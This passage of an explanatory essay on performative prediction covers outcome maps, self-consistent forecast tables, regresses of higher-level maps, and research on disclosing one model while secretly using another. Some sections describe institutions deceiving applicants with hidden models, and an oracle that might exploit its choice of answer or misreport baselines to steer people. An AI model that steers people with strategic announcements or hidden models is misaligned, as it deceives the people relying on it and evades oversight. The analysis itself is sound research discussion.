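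Karnofsky had considered a version of this argument, in which developers build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching dangerous agents. That seems a fair answer to the institute he was criticising, but in giving it he concedes that keeping tools from becoming agents requires enforcement.

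Recent data on programming assistants support both sides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

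But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. People evidently still use their judgement when they have a real choice. Anthropic published these figures while explaining why it had made a more automatic mode the default, and the low rejection rate for permission requests may partly mean that most of them are harmless. Consulting an outcome map once, before an important decision, is more like reviewing a plan, whereas approving a traffic forecast every morning is more like answering permission requests, and an official who does that may soon let software publish the top entry for her.

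### Announcing one model and using another

A planner at the bridge who announces 0.5 still knows privately that the chance of a jam is 0.2, and can use that figure to schedule road crews. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, analyse this kind of split. In their setting, an institution discloses a model θ_D, which people react to, but makes its decisions with a different model, θ_M. Its average loss is

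DPR(θ_D, θ_M) = E[ℓ(z; θ_M)], where z follows the distribution D(θ_D).

This is the performative risk from earlier, except that one model now shapes the data and another makes the predictions. If the two models are the same, the formula reduces to the ordinary performative risk.

One example is a bank that shows applicants a credit model on its website but uses a secret one to decide on loans. Another is an airline that advertises one price on a comparison site and charges a different price on its own site. The number of customers depends only on the advertised price.

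The setup numbers in their pricing simulation show how much the airline could gain. A single product has a normal price of 6, at which 9 people buy it. Each increase of 1 in the advertised price reduces the number of buyers by 1.5, and prices can range from 1 to 11.

| | Advertised price | Price charged | Customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest price | 6 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| Best prices with a gap of at most 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 9.75 | about 63 |
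| Best prices with no limit on the gap | 1 | 11 | 16.5 | 181.5 |

The last row is absurd because many customers would leave when they saw the real price. But even a gap of 1 raises revenue by about 17%.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that an institution can never do worse with two models than with one, since it could always make them identical. Under standard conditions on the loss, it does strictly better whenever the best single model isn't stable, because it can keep announcing that model and privately use a second one refitted to the resulting data. For the biased coin, a forecaster who kept announcing 0.83 but privately used the resulting probability, 0.77, would lower the average squared error from 0.183 to 0.179. Announcing certain heads would raise the true probability to 0.8, and privately using 0.8 would lower the error to 0.16.

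In simulations with 100 products, disclosing one model and secretly using another brought in more revenue than the best honest prices. Another experiment used real credit records, a small neural network, and a formula for how applicants changed their finances in response to the disclosed model. There, the secret model predicted defaults more accurately than the best model the institution could find when it disclosed the model it used.

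They then added a *deception cost*, a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models. It could represent customers leaving, damage to the institution's reputation or a regulator's fines. A large penalty reduced the institution's gains, but at penalties that left it with acceptable results, the two models remained far apart. An institution that sets its own penalty therefore has little reason to set it high enough to protect anyone.

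The researchers conclude that self-restraint isn't enough and call for regulation. One of their theorems suggests that a regulator might measure the average difference between the two models' outputs. If that difference is at most c, and the loss changes by at most L per unit change in output, then the institution can gain at most cL from the deception. To enforce such a limit, the regulator would need access to the secret model. The results show that an institution can gain from deception when people react as the formulas assume, but they don't show how often institutions do this. They also leave out users who learn about the real model over time.

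### Letting a rule decide

If a map lets its holder steer people, a designer might prefer that nobody choose the announcement. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes an oracle that reports a set of probabilities, with a rule written in advance determining which set. The rule is meant to remove the oracle's choice among several correct answers, which a capable system might learn to exploit. The paper doesn't try to stop the answer from influencing people, because they ask an oracle questions to act on its answers.

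In simple cases, the oracle can build its answer as follows:

1. Start with the probability of the event if the oracle says nothing.
2. For every set that can be made from the numbers collected so far, add the probability that would result from announcing that set.
3. Repeat until no new numbers appear.

The result is the smallest *strongly self-consistent* set. Whether readers take the whole set seriously or only part of it, the resulting probability will be in the set, and every number in the set could result from such a reading. The proof that a smallest set always exists uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's, doesn't require continuity.

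At the bridge, silence leads to 0.8, so the set starts with 0.8. Announcing 0.8 leads to 0.2, which joins the set. Announcing 0.2 leads back to 0.8. If drivers respond to the pair as they would to one of its members, the set stops growing and the oracle reports "0.2 or 0.8". No single forecast is correct here. The pair is, but it gives a driver little help.

In the bank example, the chance of failure is 0.05 if the newspaper prints nothing and also if it prints 0.05, so the oracle reports only 0.05. But suppose depositors are used to a daily figure and would run if the newspaper printed nothing, raising the chance of failure to 0.9. The oracle's set would then start with 0.9. Announcing 0.9 also leads to 0.9, so the oracle would report 0.9 and the bank would probably fail. An editor with the outcome map could have published 0.05 instead, which would also have been accurate.

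| | Outcome map, with a person choosing | Set determined by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the announcement | the person's preferences | the rule and the effect of silence |
| Bridge | 0.5, which leads to 0.2 | "0.2 or 0.8" |
| Bank, if silence keeps depositors calm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bank, if silence causes a run | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| What the predictor can still influence | its estimates, and the menu if it writes it | its estimates |

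The rule prevents the oracle and its operator from steering people towards an outcome the oracle or operator likes, but it also prevents them from steering people away from a disaster. The less one trusts the person who would otherwise choose the announcement, the better this trade-off is.

Someone still has to choose the rule. The paper offers a second version, which also includes every single forecast that would be correct if announced. For the founder, the smallest set contains 0.1 but misses 0.8 and 0.9, which repeated questions starting from the silent baseline of 0.4 also missed. The second version covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9. The paper leaves open which version is better. A third version allows only intervals. If the outcome rises smoothly with the announcement, and announcing a range never leads to an outcome beyond those of its individual numbers, the interval runs from the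 silent baseline to the fixed point reached by asking repeatedly. For a founder who reacted this way, it would run from 0.1 to 0.4.

All three versions take the outcome map as given, and the map must now cover announcements of sets as well as single numbers. Most of the map's entries will never be tested, so an oracle with wrong estimates could follow the rule and still give a bad answer. A dishonest oracle could reach the answer it wanted by misreporting what would happen if it announced nothing.

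### When people stop believing the announcements

If people learn that the service chooses its announcements for their effect, they may stop believing them, and the entries will change.

At the bridge, this could happen quickly. If the service announces 0.5 every morning, drivers will expect about ten jams in 20 mornings but see about four. If 0.5 were the true chance, four or fewer jams would occur less than 1% of the time. Drivers who keep track will conclude that the service exaggerates the chance of a jam.

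As their trust falls, the map's entry for an announcement of 0.5 rises. If they believe the announcement only half the time, the chance of a jam is 0.5, so the announcement is now accurate but prevents fewer jams. If nobody believes it, the chance is 0.8 and the service has lost its influence.

A planner should therefore consider the future harm from lost trust. On the smoothed bridge, suppose the official can announce the true 0.5 indefinitely, with jams on half of all mornings. Or she can announce 0.6 and have jams on only a fifth of mornings until drivers catch on, after which they ignore every forecast and jams occur on four-fifths of mornings. If drivers catch on after 20 mornings, she should expect 4 + 64 = 68 jams over 100 mornings, compared with 50 if she tells the truth. The lie reduces the total number of jams only if drivers believe it for more than half of the period she cares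 about. She can't use the map to predict how long they will believe it, because the map describes drivers who still trust the service.

Strategic announcements can also make readers distrust true ones. Suppose one bank in ten is insolvent and will fail with probability 0.9 whatever the newspaper prints. An editor who always wants calm publishes 0.05 for every bank, and 13.5% of them fail. Readers learn that she prints 0.05 for sound and insolvent banks alike. When a rumour starts about a sound bank, her 0.05 is true but doesn't reassure depositors, because they no longer expect her to publish 0.9 for a bank in trouble.

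This loss of belief gives planners a reason to be honest, but only where people can compare announcements with results. Drivers can do this because they see the bridge every morning, but a loan applicant sees only one decision and never the model behind it. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues expect users to notice deception that is too blatant, but add that people who need credit, insurance or a job often can't opt out. Even applicants who distrust the disclosed model may follow it because they have no other information to act on.

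## When people react to the map itself

So far we have assumed that people react to the announcement and ignore the table behind it. But if the traffic service prints its table in the morning paper, drivers can look up the entry for the day's announcement and may choose a different road because of it.

Let m be the published map, and write G(a, m) for the probability of the event when the forecaster publishes m and announces a. A *self-consistent map* is still correct after people have read it:

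m(a) = G(a, m) for every announcement a.

If nobody reads the map, G(a, m) equals f(a). If people do read it, the forecaster again has to solve an equation, this time for a whole table.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* contains a condition of the same form. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij let the whole conditional forecast influence both the reaction and the outcome, and they require each entry to match what happens once the whole forecast is published. Their forecast has an entry for each reaction, while an outcome map has an entry for each announcement. The existence argument and worked cases below are derived here by applying standard theorems to announcements and are not findings of that paper.

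### When a self-consistent map exists

Suppose the service can make k announcements. A map is then a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in a k-dimensional cube (a square if k = 2). Publishing the map leads to k outcomes, one for each announcement, which also form a point in the cube. A map is self-consistent if the two points are the same.

If small changes to the printed table cause only small changes in the outcomes, G is continuous in m. Brouwer's theorem, which the 1954 papers applied to single forecasts, then guarantees at least one self-consistent map.

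In the simplest case, drivers use the announcement only to find the right line of the table. The higher the chance of a jam on that line, the more of them divert:

G(a, m) = 0.8 − 0.6 × m(a).

Setting m(a) equal to this gives m(a) = 0.5, so the self-consistent table has 0.5 on every line. A service that didn't know the formula could print a table, record what happened after each announcement, and print the results as the next edition. If the first edition were all zeros, each entry would change to 0.8, then 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and so on, approaching 0.5. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign.

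With this table, the service also can't change the chance of a jam by choosing a different announcement, because drivers care only about the entry in the table.

Now suppose that only half of the drivers who might divert consult the table. The other half react to the announcement alone, as on the original bridge, and the chance of a jam is the average of what the two groups would cause separately. The original table, with entries of 0.8 and 0.2, is then wrong as soon as the service prints it. If the service keeps printing the latest results, its entries change as follows:

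| Edition | Announcements below 0.5 | Announcements of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Self-consistent | 0.615 | 0.385 |

There is still no correct single forecast. If the service announces 0.615, the chance of a jam is 0.385, and if it announces 0.385, the chance is 0.615. But both lines of the table are correct after everyone has read it. Brouwer's theorem requires G to be continuous in the printed entries but not in the announcement, so a self-consistent map can exist even when drivers react abruptly to the announcement, as long as they react smoothly to the table.

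### Finding the map by trial and error

Oesterheld and colleagues use Banach's theorem to give a condition that guarantees a single fixed point, and the condition extends to tables. If changing the entries always moves the outcomes by at most a fixed fraction of that change, and the fraction is below one, then exactly one map is self-consistent, and repeatedly reprinting the table with the latest results will approach it. The fraction is 0.6 in the simplest case above and 0.3 when half the drivers ignore the table.

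If drivers react more strongly, this procedure can fail to find a self-consistent map even when one exists. For example, if G(a, m) = 1 − m(a), a table with 0.5 on every line is self-consistent, but a service that started with 0.8 would keep alternating between 0.2 and 0.8.

Grunberg and Modigliani made a related point about single forecasts in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. Buck had described a forecaster who adjusts a public forecast to allow for people's reaction, but people then react to the adjusted forecast and make it false, so the forecaster adjusts it again, and so on. He argued that a correct public forecast is possible if this sequence converges. Grunberg and Modigliani call this an "admittedly tempting mistake" about their theorem.

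A forecaster who knows how people react can solve the equation in private and publish the answer the first time, so the theorem doesn't depend on a sequence of failed forecasts. Successive editions can also converge on a wrong answer. Suppose the formula 0.8 − 0.6 × m(a) holds for every entry except exactly 0.5, which makes everyone divert and lowers the chance of a jam to 0.2. Successive editions would still approach 0.5, but 0.5 would be wrong, and no other entry would be right.

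### When readers defy the table

Suppose all the drivers consult the table and react at the same cutoff of 0.5. If the entry for the day's announcement is 0.5 or more, they stay away and the chance of a jam is 0.2. If the entry is lower, they come and the chance is 0.8. An entry of 0.5 or more is therefore too high by at least 0.3, and a lower entry is too low by more than 0.3. No self-consistent map exists, which is the same problem that can arise with a single forecast.

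Every line of the table in this example is wrong, but one wrong line would be enough to make the map fail to be self-consistent. A self-consistent map must be right for every announcement, including those the service never makes.

The drivers may just be avoiding the crowd, like Palacio-Vera's hermits, rather than being contrary by nature. In his model, each person switches behaviour when the share of others they expect to cooperate passes their own critical value. Similar cutoffs for the printed entry can produce both cases here. If the drivers' cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who divert rises in proportion to the entry, which gives the smooth formula 0.8 − 0.6 × m(a). If every driver's cutoff is 0.5, the result is mass defiance.

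For defiance to rule out a self-consistent map, enough drivers must also consult the table. Suppose that 30% of the responsive drivers consult the table and defy it, while the rest react to the announcement as before. A table with 0.62 for low announcements and 0.38 for high ones is self-consistent. After a low announcement, for example, the drivers who ignore the table come and those who read 0.62 stay away, so the chance of a jam is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. In this example, a self-consistent map exists as long as fewer than half of the responsive drivers consult the table. If more than half do, their reaction pushes the chance of a jam to the opposite side of 0.5 from the number in the table.

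Even when no self-consistent map exists, the unavoidable error may be tiny. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give an example in which the outcome follows one distribution after every forecast except the forecast of that distribution. At the bridge, the chance of a jam would be 0.8 unless the table listed exactly 0.8. No entry would be correct, but 0.79 would be off by only 0.01. The shared cutoff at 0.5 is a much bigger problem for a forecaster, because the smallest possible error there is 0.3.

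Randomising the entries, as Perdomo does with single forecasts, would again make them match the frequency of jams on average. But no random mixture could also make each printed number right on its own, because every number the service might print is off by at least 0.3.

### Several self-consistent maps

Suppose that bank depositors look up the newspaper's announcement in its published table. If the entry is 0.5 or more, they run and the bank fails with probability 0.9; otherwise they stay and it fails with probability 0.05. Each entry can then be either 0.05 or 0.9 and be correct, whatever the other entry is. With one line for announcements below 0.5 and another for the rest, there are four self-consistent maps:

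| Entry for announcements below 0.5 | Entry for announcements of 0.5 or more | Correct single forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The second row is the bank's original table. In the third row, low announcements cause a run and high ones prevent it, so the bank has the same problem as the bridge. All four tables describe the same bank and depositors.

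The selection problem has therefore returned and is now larger. If the table had one line for each whole percentage, there would be 2¹⁰¹ self-consistent maps instead of four.

Publishing the table also gives its writer power over the person who makes the announcement. If the newspaper's forecaster prints the fourth table, the editor can't save the bank, because depositors will run whatever she announces. If the forecaster prints the first table, the editor can't harm the bank. When the map was private, she decided whether the bank survived. Any of the four tables would match the later evidence, so readers can't tell from the forecaster's record of accuracy that the forecaster had a choice.

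The problem remains even if the reaction is smooth. If depositors responded to each entry as they respond to the forecast in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, each entry could be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a two-line table would have nine self-consistent versions. To rule out multiple versions, the forecaster needs something like Banach's condition, which bank runs tend to violate.

### A map of the maps

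If publishing a table changes the outcomes, the forecaster could instead report how the outcomes depend on the table. This second-level map would give G(a, m) for every announcement a and every table m that the service might print. The official in charge could use it to choose both the announcement and the table.

While the second-level map stays private, its only correct version is G itself. But if drivers can read it, they may react to it too, and the forecaster will need a third-level map to describe their reaction. Publishing the third creates a need for a fourth, and so on.

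These maps quickly become too large to write out. If there are three possible announcements and each entry can only be "low" or "high", there are eight possible tables. A second-level map needs 24 entries, one for each announcement under each table, so there are 2²⁴ possible second-level maps, or about 17 million. A third-level map would need about 400 million entries.

One might hope to avoid the climb with a list of announcements so complete that it includes every possible table over the list itself. Cantor's theorem, a standard result about the sizes of sets, rules this out. Suppose that each announcement a on the list consists of publishing a table mₐ, which has an entry for every announcement on the list. Now build a new table d as follows:

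- if mₐ has "high" as its entry for a, then d has "low" there;
- if mₐ has "low" as its entry for a, then d has "high" there.

The new table differs from every table on the list in at least one place, so it can't be on the list. The same argument works for infinite lists, so there are more maps than announcements whenever there are at least two possible outcomes.

Cantor's theorem limits how complete a map can be, but it doesn't prevent a map from being correct. When G(a, m) = 0.8 − 0.6 × m(a), the table with 0.5 on every line is self-consistent, even though there are far more possible tables than announcements. A forecaster who finds such a table can publish it and stop. The climb is unavoidable only for someone who wants to publish a full account of what every possible report would do, including that account itself.

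The hierarchy might close for a narrower class of maps. *My take on higher-order game theory* suggests this for players who reason about each other's strategies, using domain theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with functions of other functions. Cantor's argument doesn't apply there because domain theory admits only functions that are continuous in a special sense. According to the post, the hierarchy should end at infinity, though the author hadn't worked out the details. For forecasts, closing the hierarchy this way would presumably mean excluding abrupt reactions or leaving some entries undefined.

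### Morgenstern's regress and Howard's metagames

Morgenstern described an older regress in his 1928 book. *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) reproduces an account from *Fortune Tellers*, Walter Friedman's history of early American forecasters. Morgenstern compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all. Morgenstern saw "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions", and thought adding more people made it worse.

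Morgenstern's regress stays at the level of single forecasts. Each correction replaces one choice of station, or one forecast, with another, so a fixed point can end it. Suppose Holmes escapes whenever the two men get off at different stations, and Moriarty catches him otherwise. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing his plan, even if he knows the other's method. A published forecast that Holmes will go to Dover with probability one half would then be correct. Morgenstern later developed game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, and their 1944 book used the same example.

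The regress of maps is different because each step produces a new kind of report. Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, which he developed in the 1960s and extended in *‘General’ Metagames* (1974), has the same structure. In a metagame, a player chooses a policy that specifies a response to each choice the other player might make. The other player can then choose a policy that specifies a response to each of those policies.

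In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each has two actions, so Bob has four policies for responding to Ann's action, including "match Ann", and Ann has 2⁴ = 16 policies for responding to Bob's policy. Suppose she cooperates only if his policy is to match her. If Bob matches and Ann cooperates, neither gains by changing, because Ann would get mutual defection if she defected, and any other policy of Bob's would make her defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when the players choose policies, although it isn't in the original game.

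The number of policies grows as Cantor's argument requires, but Howard's players have an easier task than a forecaster. They can adopt any policy because they are deciding what to do themselves, whereas a forecaster's map is a claim about what other people will do, and their reactions to it can make it false.

*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* explores a similar hierarchy, in which players act, react to actions, plan around reactions, and so on. With two players, the chain ends in definite actions if one player reasons exactly one level above the other. If both reason at the same level, there may be no agreed place to start. A forecaster who knows how drivers respond to every table is one level above them and can look for a self-consistent one. But if the bank's depositors try to work out which of the four tables the newspaper would choose, while the newspaper chooses based on what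 it expects them to believe, neither side is above the other, and the hierarchy doesn't determine which table they will settle on.

### What stops the regress

An outcome map is vulnerable because its readers can react to it in a way that its entries don't fix:

```
  announcement a
                 \
                   reaction  -->  outcome
                 /
  published map m

  (all arrows run from left to right)
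```

Each entry of the map holds the announcement fixed, but the map itself can still affect the outcome through people's reactions to it. If the forecaster conditions on the reaction instead, neither the announcement nor the map has any further effect on the outcome. This is forecast-invariance again, which already allows for people who read the whole report.

Suppose drivers read that a jam at the bridge has probability 0.2 if they divert, so they expect a clear road and all come. The probability of a jam is then 0.8, as given in the report's other line. The drivers' reaction only changes which line applies, so both lines remain correct.

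Higher-level maps add nothing to such a report. A second-level map would give the chance of a jam for each reaction under each printed version of the report, but those chances would be 0.2 and 0.8 whichever version was printed. Publishing the second-level map would not change them either, as long as people's response to it affects the outcome only through the reactions the map conditions on.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's Theorem 1 implies that a forecaster who knows only the causal graph can't rely on any condition weaker than this separation, even if only the entries for reactions that can occur must be correct. A forecaster who knows more, such as a smooth formula for G, can still use the existence argument above.

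### Forecasting the reaction brings the problem back

Drivers who read the two lines will want to know which one will apply. But if the service publishes a probability q that drivers will divert, q is a single forecast that can influence what it predicts. Suppose drivers take the road if q is at least 0.5, because they expect it to be clear, and divert otherwise. The true probability of diverting is then 0 if q is at least 0.5 and 1 if q is lower, so no q is correct. If depositors instead run when the published probability of a run is at least 0.5 and stay otherwise, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both correct. The bank's chance of failure is 0.05 if the forecast is 0 and 0.9 if it is 1. The nonexistence and selection problems therefore both return, even though the entries for each reaction are still right.

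Palacio-Vera's model gives some reason for optimism about q at the bridge. In the model, people revise their expectations after each error, and a group with enough hermits settles into a stable pattern. A forecaster who can predict that pattern privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how much people believe the forecast. If the group consists of trackers, as at the bank, a correct public forecast is possible when people fully believe it, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

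The service can therefore publish q separately, with a warning that it is less reliable than the rest of the report. If q is wrong, drivers will have misjudged how likely each line was to apply, but the chance of a jam will still be 0.2 if they divert and 0.8 if they come.
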